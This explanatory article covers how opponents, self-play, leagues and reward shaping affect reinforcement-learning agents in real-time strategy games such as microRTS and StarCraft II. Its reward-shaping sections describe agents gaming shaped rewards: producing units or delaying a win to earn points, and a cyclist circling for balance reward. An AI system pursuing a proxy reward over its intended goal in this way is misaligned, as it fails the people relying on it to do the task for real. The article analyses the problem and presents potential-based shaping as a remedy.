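When the agent happened to complete its first barracks and protect both it and some combat units, it usually won. It could therefore beat Droplet from positions like those in its other games, but it had trouble with a position it had rarely encountered.

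The form of the observation probably made the problem worse. The 27 numbers for each cell describe only the current position, so the agent cannot tell from them that it has already lost a barracks. A position with some resources in stock and no barracks resembles the opening, when building one is normally a good idea. Nearby enemy workers distinguish the two positions, but the agent had few games from which to learn to fight them off before rebuilding. The reward may also have contributed, since the agent received it for every combat unit it produced, and only a barracks can produce them. Huang and colleagues describe the lost barracks as a rare experience for their agent, but they did not test this explanation by adding such positions to the training.

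They proposed adding bots like Droplet to the pool, but noted that search-based bots slow training down a great deal. The 24 games together supplied 300 million steps, or 12.5 million steps each. If all the games advance together and Droplet uses its full 100 milliseconds at each step, waiting for Droplet's moves in just one game would take roughly two weeks in total, while the best agent's entire training took 63 hours. A script that runs quickly is a far more convenient training partner, so the choice of pool tends to reflect computing time as well as the opponents the agent will eventually face.

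### Trained and held-out opponents in 2026

The October 2026 paper by Leenders and colleagues allows a closer comparison between training opponents and held-out opponents, which the agent meets only in the test. Their conventional PPO agent began training mostly against weak bots. RandomBiasedAI was the opponent in 24 of the 40 games against bots at first and in only two at the end, when CoacAI, Mayari and TMA together accounted for 30. Another 16 games used self-play against frozen policies. Most of these were earlier versions of the agent, and one was Huang and colleagues' GridNet agent. In the last phase, CoacAI was the opponent in 25% of all 56 games, Mayari and TMA in 14% each, and WorkerRush and LightRush in 7% each.

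The researchers then froze the agent and played 100 games against each opponent, always on the same 16×16 training map and from the same side. The win rates below leave out draws.

| Opponent | Met in training | Won–lost–drawn | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | yes | 100–0–0 | 1.00 |
| Mayari | yes | 100–0–0 | 1.00 |
| CoacAI | yes | 98–2–0 | 0.98 |
| WorkerRush | yes | 97–2–1 | 0.98 |
| LightRush | yes | 98–2–0 | 0.98 |
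| Huang and colleagues' GridNet agent | yes, among the frozen policies | 60–38–2 | 0.61 |
| RAISocketAI | no | 1–98–1 | 0.01 |
| ObiBotKenobi | no | 54–45–1 | 0.55 |
| Droplet | no | 96–4–0 | 0.96 |
| Aggrobot | no | 99–1–0 | 0.99 |
| RangedRush | no | 100–0–0 | 1.00 |
| HeavyRush | no | 100–0–0 | 1.00 |

A 7% share was enough for the agent to beat each of the two rushes almost as reliably as it beat TMA and Mayari. It did about as well against four of the six held-out opponents, so an unfamiliar opponent is not necessarily hard to beat. Those four are among the weaker agents in the ranking, and two of them use the same type of rush as LightRush with a different unit.

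Among stronger opponents, familiarity appears to matter more. TMA ranks above ObiBotKenobi both overall and on this map, so strength alone would have made TMA the harder opponent. RAISocketAI is less informative because it is both unfamiliar and ranked first.

Meeting an opponent in training did not always prevent losses either. The agent lost 38 games to the GridNet agent, one of up to nine frozen policies that shared the 16 self-play games. If all nine appeared equally often, the GridNet agent played in only about 3% of all the training games. It was also the only learned opponent that was not an earlier version of the agent itself, so the table does not separate the effect of its small share of games from that of its different style of play.

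Game records show that some of the victories were specialised. In 99 of the 100 games against TMA, the agent's workers destroyed TMA's barracks at step 405 and its base at step 425. The 100 games followed only six distinct courses. Against RAISocketAI, the agent played the same way, training hardly any military units, and lost 98 times. Against ObiBotKenobi, it built a barracks and trained mostly ranged units. Ranged units may have been the wrong choice, since a second, command-following agent in the same study did far better against ObiBotKenobi with light units than with ranged ones.

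Droplet, which Huang and colleagues' agent had struggled against, won only four games here. The newer agent had trained against another search-based bot, Rojo, in the second and third of its five training phases. This may have helped, but the two agents also differ in their networks, training length and other training opponents, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

All of these results come from a single training run. One hundred games measure that frozen agent reasonably well. For 54 wins in 99 decisive games, a standard 95% interval runs from about 45% to 64%. That interval accounts for chance variation between games but not between training runs. Another run with a different random start might have settled on light units and beaten ObiBotKenobi easily, or developed a new weakness against Aggrobot. Leenders and colleagues also did not train a matching agent with ObiBotKenobi in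 the training pool, which would have tested directly whether its absence caused the defeats.

### A script as a target for practice

RAISocketAI's development comes closer to such a test, because Goodfriend measured the agent before and after he added a particular script to its training. The first version, trained only by self-play, won 91% of its games against the pool of bots that Huang and colleagues had used, but only 20% against CoacAI. The agent had never played CoacAI in training, so these defeats did not lower the training objective.

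Goodfriend then fine-tuned the policy with CoacAI as the opponent in half of the games. With $p_i = 0.5$ and $w_i = 0.2$, defeats by CoacAI now lowered the objective by 0.4, so winning those games offered by far the largest improvement. In two further rounds, the agent played a quarter of its games against CoacAI and a quarter against Mayari. By the end, it won 98% of its games overall and about 90% against each of the two scripts.

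Besides changing the opponents, Goodfriend shifted the reward towards winning, corrected the action mask, adjusted the network and trained the policy for longer. The gain against CoacAI therefore does not isolate the effect of practice, although practice is the most obvious explanation for so large a rise.

A fixed script is easier to beat because it does not change during training. Many scripts also make the same moves whenever the position is the same. When Leenders and colleagues repeated games between their bots, every game was identical in 191 of the 520 combinations of players, side and map. If a policy happens to find a sequence of orders that defeats such a script, the same sequence will work next time. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat the sequence, which gives it more winning games to learn from. If the opponent varied its play, the sequence would sometimes fail.

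To beat CoacAI, Huang and colleagues' best agent usually harvested with two workers, destroyed the enemy base with a finely tuned worker rush, and then built combat units. CoacAI's rules never changed, however many thousands of games it lost. A learner's win rate against a script it trained against is a poor estimate of its general strength, because the rate also depends on how thoroughly the learner has found that script's weaknesses.

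In a tournament, training against a fixed set of opponents helps a learned agent against old scripts but not new ones. A competitor can download last year's winner and train against it, but can't train against a program that a rival is still writing. RAISocketAI's 2023 results fit this pattern. It did better against Mayari, which it had trained against, than against ObiBotKenobi, a weaker but new entry.

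A learned policy also becomes a fixed target once its developer stops training it, as RAISocketAI was for LISS's developers. The side that can still change after seeing the other has the advantage, which partly explains why learned agents get excellent results in their developers' tests but mixed results against new opponents.

### Rules in positions their authors never saw

Scripts have no training distribution, although their programmers usually have certain kinds of games in mind. WorkerRush, for example, can find the closest enemy unit in any position, whether ten enemy workers surround its base or one soldier remains in a distant corner. Its programmer did not have to foresee either case, because the attack rule uses only distance and ownership, which mean the same thing in every position.

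A neural network also produces an order in every position. But if its behaviour depends on something like "the closest enemy", it has to learn an approximation of it from the positions in its training. The approximation may be very good in those positions and poor in others, and a high training win rate does not show where it is poor.

A scripted rule can apply in a situation where following it is a mistake. If Droplet destroyed LightRush's barracks, LightRush would start another as soon as it had the resources, even with enemy workers still beside the building site, and could repeat the mistake of Huang and colleagues' agent. The two cases differ mainly in how they would be fixed. LightRush's programmer could forbid new barracks while enemy workers are near the base. The usual fix for a learned policy is to train it further in games where the problem occurs, then check that it still beats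 its earlier opponents.

Some rules also depend on unstated assumptions. For example, attacking the closest enemy works only if the attackers can reach it. On NoWhereToRun9x8, one of the competition's maps, a wall of resources separates the two players, and the workers in a simple rush cannot get through until someone harvests a gap. TMA favours ranged units there, but only because it has a hand-written rule for that case.

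More elaborate scripts can contain more of these assumptions. CoacAI ranks sixth when Leenders and colleagues combine its results from both starting sides and all three maps. It ranks fourth if it always starts from the second side, and tenth on one of the maps. Its rules evidently suit some positions much better than others, even when no opponent has practised against them.

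## Training by self-play

A policy can also train by self-play, against itself or frozen copies of its earlier versions. Nobody has to write the opponents, and they improve as the policy does. Self-play helps most at the beginning, when the policy still acts at random. It would lose every game to CoacAI, so a reward for winning would not show which actions were useful, whereas it wins as often as it loses against a copy of itself.

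The win rate during self-play training does not measure strength, because any policy scores 50% against an exact copy of itself, counting a draw as half a win. Developers therefore test a policy against its earlier versions, but it can beat all of them and still lose to a short script. It may never have trained against an opponent that played like the script, or it may once have been able to beat the script and lost that ability while adapting to newer opponents.

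Goodfriend trained an agent by behaviour cloning and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning. Its average win rate rose from 71% to 88%, but it forgot how to beat POLightRush on one 16×16 map, where its win rate fell from 100% to 0%.

### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

Suppose a game offers three strategies. A rusher attacks early with cheap units, an economy player spends everything on growth, and a defender buys soldiers before expanding. The rusher beats the economy player in 80% of games, because the attack arrives before the economy player has benefited from its growth. The economy player beats the defender in 80%, because the defender has spent money on soldiers when no early attack is coming. The defender beats the rusher in 80%. Two players with the same strategy each win half their games against each other. Strategies like these are non-transitive: A beats B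 and B beats C, but C beats A.

If self-play starts with a policy that always rushes, the best response to it (the strategy with the highest win rate against it) is defence. The best response to defence is economy, and the best response to economy is a rush, so the third update brings back the original policy. Ratings can make this look like steady progress. If each new version beats the previous one 80% of the time, it leads that version by about 240 points in the Elo system used in chess. A developer who rated each version only against its predecessor would record a gain of more than 700 points over the three updates.

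Training against a sample of all past versions, rather than just the latest, counteracts the cycling. Once the sample contains equal numbers of rushers, economy players and defenders, any strategy wins

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2}{3} = 0.5$$

of its games against it, so no switch brings a gain. Game theorists call a state in which neither player can gain by switching a Nash equilibrium. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, a paper about a StarCraft II agent, describe self-play against past versions as a way of approximating one. But the equilibrium in this example is the mix of versions, and the newest version may still be a pure rusher.

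The table shows how five ways of playing the game do against each strategy.

| | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rush | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Always economy | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Always defence | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Rush 60%, economy 20%, defence 20% | 50% | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| Equal mix | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Exploitability measures how far an opponent can push a policy below an even result. If $w(\pi, \sigma)$ is the win rate of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, averaged over both starting sides, then

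$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \min_{\sigma} w(\pi, \sigma)$$

where the minimum runs over all possible opponents. The pure rusher has an exploitability of 0.3, the uneven mix 0.12 and the equal mix 0.

Low exploitability does not guarantee a good tournament result. In a field of 60% economy players, 20% rushers and 20% defenders, a player that always rushes wins 62% of its games, while one that chooses equally among the three strategies wins only 50%. A one-sided script can therefore finish ahead of a more balanced player when enough of its opponents use a strategy it beats.

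### RAISocketAI before and after fine-tuning

Nobody can compute a microRTS policy's exploitability exactly, because that would mean checking every possible opponent, but any opponent that beats the policy gives a lower bound. The self-play version of RAISocketAI, trained on the five smaller maps that the competition had announced, won 91% of its games against the 13 benchmark bots but only 20% against one of them, CoacAI. If none of the games against CoacAI were draws, this version's exploitability was at least 0.3, as high as the pure rusher's. Yet it won about 97% of its games against the other twelve bots, if all 13 counted equally in the average.

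Three rounds of fine-tuning against CoacAI and Mayari then raised RAISocketAI's win rate to 98% overall and about 90% against each of the two scripts. These results don't limit how much other opponents could exploit it. On three maps, it did not win a single game against the programs that LISS later produced. The gains from fine-tuning also don't explain why self-play had failed against CoacAI. Testing the saved versions against CoacAI in order would distinguish between two explanations. If some early versions beat CoacAI and later ones lost to it, forgetting would be the likely cause. If no version beat it, self-play had probably never produced a comparable opponent.

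Huang and colleagues found that self-play did not improve their agents' win rate. A software bug that Goodfriend discovered may partly explain this result. Resources belong to nobody, but when the agent was the second player, the software labelled them as the opponent's. Self-play therefore trained the same network on two conflicting descriptions of the game, one for each side. Huang and colleagues tested their agents only as the first player, where the labels were correct, so the bug could have harmed the results only through training.

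Goodfriend thinks the bug probably contributed to the lack of improvement. Repeating the original experiment with only the bug fixed would show how much. He fixed self-play in his own software, so the bug probably doesn't explain RAISocketAI's defeats by CoacAI.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors, in which no single strategy is best. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league, a growing population of agents that play each other. New agents branched off from existing ones, and frozen copies of older agents stayed as opponents. Early in training, the agents favoured quick, risky rushes. They later moved on to other strategies, such as building more workers than a base would normally have. New agents could still face the earlier rushing agents and lose to them.

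In the version that DeepMind completed later in 2019, each agent had one of three roles. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes the match-ups below.

| Role | Trains against | What this encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | itself and all frozen players | playing well against everyone |
| Main exploiter | the main agents | finding weaknesses in the main agents |
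| League exploiter | all frozen players | finding weaknesses that the whole league shares |

An exploiter does not have to play well in general. If the main agent in the three-strategy game had drifted towards constant rushing, a main exploiter would only need to learn defence. A frozen copy of this exploiter would then join the league, and the main agent would lose to that copy until it learned to do something else. Exploiters in effect search for the minimum in the definition of exploitability, but they may miss some weaknesses.

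The league also gave difficult opponents more games. Goodfriend describes the method as a prioritised form of self-play that concentrates on the earlier agents hardest to beat. One simple rule of this type sets each opponent's share of the games in proportion to how often the learner loses to it:

$$p_i = \frac{1 - w_i}{\sum_j (1 - w_j)}$$

If the learner wins 95%, 80% and 20% of its games against three old agents, their shares of the training games are about 5%, 19% and 76%. An old rusher that no longer wins is rarely played, but its share rises again if the learner forgets how to defend against rushes. With the fixed shares of the previous section, an opponent gets the same amount of play however often the learner loses to it.

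The league started with agents trained to copy human players from replays. Before any reinforcement learning, these first AlphaStar agents beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. Exploiters could also return to the human-like policy each time they added a player to the league, so their next search for weaknesses began from a broad range of human play rather than from the narrow strategy that had just succeeded.

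Han and colleagues count three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters in the final version, which together produced 900 players in 44 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on this version, reports that the system reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. But a high rank on a public ladder comes from games against many people, most of whom are not preparing to beat one particular agent.

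### How MaNa won the rematch

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind used a different agent for each game, chosen from the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit within the league. MaNa therefore could not study one agent's habits and use them in the next game.

In January 2019, MaNa found and exploited a weakness in a new AlphaStar agent within a single live game. He repeatedly threatened its base with a flying transport, and AlphaStar kept bringing its army home. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), this slowed AlphaStar's economy, and MaNa won after the agent had made the same mistake many times. Defending the base was a reasonable response to any one threat, but it became a weakness because MaNa could trigger it whenever he liked while his own army grew.

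The new agent was a prototype that had trained for only seven days. It also had to move a camera around the map, while the earlier agents could see everything in sight of their units at once. Either difference could have contributed to the defeat, and one game shows little about the agent's general strength. DeepMind's internal ratings put this camera version well above both professionals and almost level with a new agent that did not need a camera, but those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may never have tried MaNa's plan.

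OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which also trained by self-play, lost to human players in August 2018 at The International, the game's main tournament. They were playing a cut-down version of the game, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. OpenAI Five's later success shows that a self-play agent can overcome such defeats with further development.

### Leagues with less computing power

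Han and colleagues, a team at Tencent, tried to copy AlphaStar's league with much less hardware. Their system ran 6,300 games at a time, compared with AlphaStar's 192,000. They also limited the task to one map and one of the three races, the Zerg. Their first league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Its agents improved steadily over five days of training but developed little variety in strategy. The team attributes this to the nature of Zerg-versus-Zerg games and to insufficient exploration. The main agent could not learn from the exploiters how to handle strategies that they never discovered.

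To create more variety, the team fine-tuned their human-like policy on six separate collections of human replays, each featuring particular units or strategies, and started new exploiters from the six resulting policies. Other exploiters continued the training of old agents that still had weaknesses. Hand-written rules also guided the main agent in a few critical situations.

After five days in the revised league, the main agent could beat StarCraft II's built-in "Insane" opponent, which it had never met in training. It then won 14 of 15 games against three ranked human players: 5–0 against one in the diamond tier, and 5–0 and 4–1 against two in the higher master tier. Neither master player specialised in Zerg, and fifteen games are too few to estimate exploitability well, particularly if the players had no time to look for weaknesses. The experiment suggests that variety must be deliberately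 built into a small league, since more training alone had not provided it.

The training method for ROA-Star, a later StarCraft II agent, changed the exploiters in another way, by giving them explicit goals to direct their search for weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang et al. (a different group from the microRTS researchers) report that these exploiters were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league as a whole. They also report training a stronger agent than AlphaStar with orders of magnitude less computing.

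ROA-Star's agents also try to model what the opponent is doing and respond to it during the game. In the three-strategy example, suppose an agent can identify the opponent's strategy before choosing its own. If it is right two times in three, and its mistakes fall equally on the other two strategies, it wins

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.2 = 0.65$$

of its games. The equal mix never does better than 50%. Real games often allow this kind of adaptation, because players can scout and change their plans. But an opponent can also exploit a predictable response, as MaNa did, so modelling the opponent doesn't by itself make an agent safe.

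A small league in microRTS had much less success. Banerjee (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Planning in Air Battle Management (RLAR)*, trained agents for maps of up to 16×16 cells with fog of war. Training had four stages:

1. Two agents play each other, and the system saves successful versions as league policies.
2. New agents, the league exploiters, learn to beat these policies.
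3. The exploiters train against many different league policies to make them more robust.
4. The final agents train against league policies and exploiters together.

Banerjee tested the resulting agent against MicroPhantom and MentalSeal, two hand-written programs from the microRTS competition that had not been used in the four stages. The agent played each program ten times from each side on each of 30 maps. It beat MicroPhantom in many games that the initial policy had drawn. Against MentalSeal, which had beaten the initial policy in nearly every game, it won only 12 to 14 of the 300 games from each side.

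In the project's other experiments, the initial policy learned by copying games between MicroPhantom and MentalSeal, and the league probably started from the same policy. If so, the agent had already trained on both programs' play but still did not learn to beat MentalSeal.

Banerjee suspects that the agent had too little training. Each of the first three stages lasted only 1,000 to 1,500 games. The first stage produced more than 40 policies for one side but only eight for the other, so Banerjee kept eight from each, which left the final agents with few strategies to practise against.

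Differences in the programs' armies and spending are another possible explanation. MentalSeal trained far more light and ranged units than the learned agent, which gathered only about half as many resources. MicroPhantom gathered even more than MentalSeal but left over 40% unspent and never trained ranged units. The learned agent spent almost everything it gathered, so it could exploit an opponent that wasted resources and still be unprepared for one that spent a larger income well.

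### Nim, where a short rule plays perfectly

In microRTS, a script may win because it is good or because the learned policy has had too little training. The game of Nim allows a cleaner comparison, since a short rule gives perfect play. Two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player may take any number from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and mark each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The result is called the nim-sum. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

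```
1       0001
3       0011
5       0101
7       0111
9       1001
        ----
nim-sum 1001
```

A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can always win. Here, taking the whole heap of nine leaves a nim-sum of zero. Any move the opponent makes next will make it non-zero, and the player can then return it to zero.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained agents to play Nim using the methods of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero learns by self-play and chooses its moves by tree search, using a policy network to guide which moves it examines and a value network to estimate who is winning. Zhou and Riis did not give their agents the nim-sum rule.

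| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Elo rating against earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | rose quickly |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | rose slowly |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | levelled off after about 420 rounds of training |

With seven heaps, the value network was no better than chance at telling winning positions from losing ones. The agent still gained rating points against its earlier versions before levelling off, so improvement in self-play did not require a reliable estimate of who was winning.

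Even the five-heap agent had serious gaps. In the starting position, its policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. Search did not correct the error. The value network correctly rated the position after taking eight as bad for the agent, but the policy network directed so little of the search to the winning move that it received only about nine of more than four million simulations (0.00021%).

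Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it wins from the starting position and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. A champion can steer games towards familiar positions, so its results may look excellent until an opponent leads it into unfamiliar ones. They relate their findings to attacks that have exposed weaknesses in strong Go programs.

Two further experiments suggest that the main difficulty lay in the networks rather than in self-play. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced both networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. With five heaps, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network, while the value table did about as well as the value network. In the other, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The networks learned this within ten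 rounds of training.

Standard Nim is hard for a network because the nim-sum depends on whether counts are odd or even. A small change to one heap can turn a winning position into a losing one, and seeing all the heaps but one gives no indication of who is winning. Zhou and Riis tested only one type of network and do not claim that AlphaZero's method can never master the game. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, shows that adding the previous position to the input makes the task easier, because the network can then learn how to respond to the last change instead of evaluating the whole position.

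RTS games suit learning better in this respect. An army twice the size of the opponent's is usually a good sign even if some of the map is hidden, so an approximate judgement is useful. Scripts such as WorkerRush and CoacAI follow rules that work well in many games, but unlike the winning strategy in Nim, they cannot always return to a winning position after the opponent moves.

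## How the reward shapes what the agent learns

A reward for winning matches the goal exactly, but an untrained agent that loses every game, as it would against CoacAI, can learn very little from it. The value function soon learns to predict a loss from every position. Because each game then ends as predicted, the advantage estimates stay close to zero.

An agent learns only a little from a lucky win, because it gave hundreds of orders in that game and the reward does not show which of them mattered. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, compare this to a soccer player who receives credit or blame only after a goal. Self-play lets an agent win some games early in training, but it does not solve this problem. Designers therefore add rewards for events that usually help a player win.

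### What the microRTS agents earned points for

Huang and colleagues trained their agents with these values:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +10 |
| Losing the game | −10 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Ordering a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

They chose the reward values by hand, with very little tuning, and kept the reward for winning fairly small because very large rewards had seemed to make reinforcement learning work less well. The agent receives points when an event begins, so an attack order earns a point four or five steps before the blow lands.

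An agent earns 12 points for training three combat units, which is more than it earns for winning. The difference between winning and losing is 20 points, as much as the agent earns for training five combat units. An agent that trains six extra combat units and loses the game as a result therefore comes out four points ahead, before discounting.

Discounting makes the imbalance much larger at the start of a game. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the opening position of a win 900 steps away and of a combat unit 100 steps away is

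$$10 \times 0.99^{900} \approx 0.001, \qquad 4 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 1.5$$

The reward for a combat unit is more than a thousand times the reward for a win, so an opening that produces soldiers quickly will earn this agent a high reward almost regardless of its effect on the final result.

The imbalance shrinks as the end of the game approaches. A win 100 steps away is worth about 3.7 points, and one ten steps away is worth about 9. A decision that turns a loss into a win outweighs a combat unit produced immediately if fewer than about 160 steps remain. The value function also helps, because it lets the policy get credit for improving its position without waiting for the result. It first learns that positions just before a win are good, then that the positions leading to them are. But the value function predicts discounted rewards, so it can't make a distant win count for more than the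 discount allows.

Rewards for events can also make it worthwhile to postpone a win. Suppose the agent could win at any time. Winning now earns 10 points, while waiting one step earns that step's rewards plus a win worth 9.9. Waiting is better if the agent collects more than 0.1 points per step, which is the rate it earns by harvesting one resource every ten steps. The incentive is limited because resources run out and Huang and colleagues stopped training games after 2,000 steps.

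The reward was still useful. Soldiers and resources help to win games, and the best agent trained with these values won most of its test games. But the aim of earning reward can diverge from the aim of winning.

### High scores without wins

Huang and colleagues recorded each game's total shaped reward separately from its result. When they repeated the same training with different random starts, the agents usually reached nearly the same total, but their win–loss records could differ drastically. They describe this as a common drawback of shaped rewards, which agents sometimes overfit to.

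The totals can mislead. For example, an agent could have lower totals in a game it wins with an early worker rush than in one where it builds a large economy and army but loses.

| | Rush, won | Large army, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Result | +10 | −10 |
| Resources harvested | 6 | 20 |
| Workers produced | 5 | 5 |
| Buildings | 0 | 0.2 (one barracks) |
| Combat units | 0 | 24 (six units) |
| Attacks ordered | 12 | 10 |
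| Total | 33 | 49.2 |

A developer who looked only at total reward would keep the agent that lost. Huang and colleagues avoided this by choosing agents on their win–loss record, but they did so after training, and within each run the policy was still learning to maximise total reward.

The GridNet agents, which order all their units at once, also collected much more shaped reward than the agents that order one unit at a time, yet their win–loss records were similar. In the games, the researchers saw the GridNet agents build more barracks, produce more combat units and harvest more effectively, using three workers where other bots used fewer. All of these earn points. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how the two methods assign credit, since one rewards each unit's order individually and the other rewards the player's combined move.

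Similar problems occur outside RTS games. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that should ride a bicycle to a distant goal and earns an extra reward for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles and keep collecting the balance reward. In another example, a robot soccer player earns a reward for getting the ball, and the accumulated reward for touching it can outweigh the reward for scoring. Weighting the rewards carefully might fix either case, but this is tricky in practice, according to the slides.

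### Payments that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a form of shaping that does not change which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state of the game according to how promising it looks. The agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the payment

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

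for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. It gains when the position improves and pays the gain back when the position gets worse.

Over a whole game that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel because each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. If the designer also sets the potential to zero in every final state, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the game starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies keep the same ranking.

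Suppose the potential is four points for each combat unit the agent owns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one unit brings these payments:

| Event | Direct payment | Payment from the potential |
|---|---|---|
| The unit appears | +4 | +3.96 |
| Each further step it survives | 0 | −0.04 |
| The unit dies or the game ends | 0 | −4 |

After discounting, the rewards in the last column add up to zero however long the unit lives, so an agent gains nothing from soldiers that don't help it win. With direct rewards, it keeps four points for each soldier it produces and can earn four more by replacing one it has lost. The cyclist likewise no longer gains by riding in circles, because returning to an earlier state returns the potential to its earlier value.

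Shaping rewards that sum to zero can still help, because the agent receives the 3.96 points as soon as the unit appears, long before the result of the game. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) considers some learning algorithms that store an estimate of the return for each action in each state. It proves that adding the shaping rewards leads to the same updates as leaving the reward alone and starting those estimates from the potential. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start in judging positions. PPO does not store such a list of estimates, so the proof does not cover most microRTS agents, though the equivalence is still a helpful way to understand shaping.

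If the potential of a final state isn't zero, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the total, and an agent can earn points by ending the game with a large army even if it loses. The same applies when a time limit stops the game.

### What carries over to two players

If the opponent's policy is fixed, a player in a two-player game faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and adding potential-based rewards does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for both players, so these rewards do not change the Nash equilibria either. Lu and colleagues proved this for games with any number of players, each of whom may have a different potential function. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of the same result in 2011, while Lu and colleagues' paper was under review.

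Lu and colleagues also proved a kind of converse. If the added rewards do not have the potential-based form, there may be a game in which they change the equilibria. Direct rewards do not necessarily change them in every game. In microRTS, a policy that wins quickly might also collect the most points, but the designer has no general guarantee that it will.

*ARMS* (2026), a paper about shaping rewards automatically, gives a different condition for games without chance events, such as microRTS in its default form. If a new reward ranks all possible courses of the game in the same order as the old one, the equilibria stay the same. The values of Huang and colleagues do not meet this condition because a lost game can score higher than a won one, as the two invented games above show.

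The potential must depend only on the state, not on what the other player has just done. Other changes to the reward can change the game's equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, which may be welcome but does not solve the original game.

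Rewarding players directly for harvesting resources and training units can change an RTS game in a similar way. When the reward depends only on the result, one player's gain is the other's loss. With direct rewards, both players can gain at the same time, and two copies of a policy may collect more from a long, peaceful build-up than from a short fight. The policy won't get that peaceful build-up against a script that attacks early.

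The guarantee for potential-based rewards covers equilibria and best replies, which RTS agents never reach exactly. It doesn't cover a policy whose training stopped after 300 million steps, and it doesn't help the designer choose a useful potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that earlier studies reported faster learning with potentials, but typically on small problems such as grid worlds. Most of the successful work in robotics had used direct rewards instead.

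### Paying for the balance of forces

Two RTS projects have rewarded the agent for its strength relative to the opponent's. In CodeCraft, the game of programmable drones, Winter (2021), in *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each player a score $S$ equal to the total cost of its drones, adjusted for damage. At each step, the agent received the change in

$$\frac{2\,S_{\text{self}}}{S_{\text{self}} + S_{\text{opponent}}} - 1$$

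This quantity is 0 when the two sides are equal, 0.2 when the agent owns 60% of the total, and 1 when the opponent has nothing left. In games that end with one side eliminated, the changes add up to 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The winner also gets 2 extra points. The agent earns nothing overall for building a drone and then losing it, much as with a potential, although the quantity does not return to zero at the end. Winter also set the discount closer to 1, at 0.999, so a 10-point win 900 steps away would be worth about 4 points at the start rather than 0.001.

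The CodeCraft agents also learned when their only reward was 2 points for winning, though they ended up less capable. This shows that an untrained agent can learn from a sparse reward. Training began on tiny maps, where even random movement often led to fights, so early games gave the policy something to learn from.

The other project used potential-based shaping in Generals.io. A player wins this game by taking the cell that holds the opponent's general. Every owned cell produces one army unit every 25 turns. Castles produce one each turn, but capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units. A player who captures castles too early may have too few units left for defence.

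Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, began with behaviour cloning on 16,320 games that featured highly rated players, then continued with self-play. The basic reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To this they added payments from the potential

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\Phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\Phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\Phi_{\text{castle}}, \qquad \Phi_x = \frac{\log(x_{\text{agent}} / x_{\text{enemy}})}{\log(\text{max ratio})}$$

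where the maximum ratio is a constant that keeps each part between −1 and 1. If this constant were 10, an agent with twice the opponent's land but equal armies and castles would have a potential of about 0.09. With half the opponent's land, it would have −0.09. Thanks to the logarithm, one player's potential is always the negative of the other's, so the shaped game is still one in which a player gains only what the other loses.

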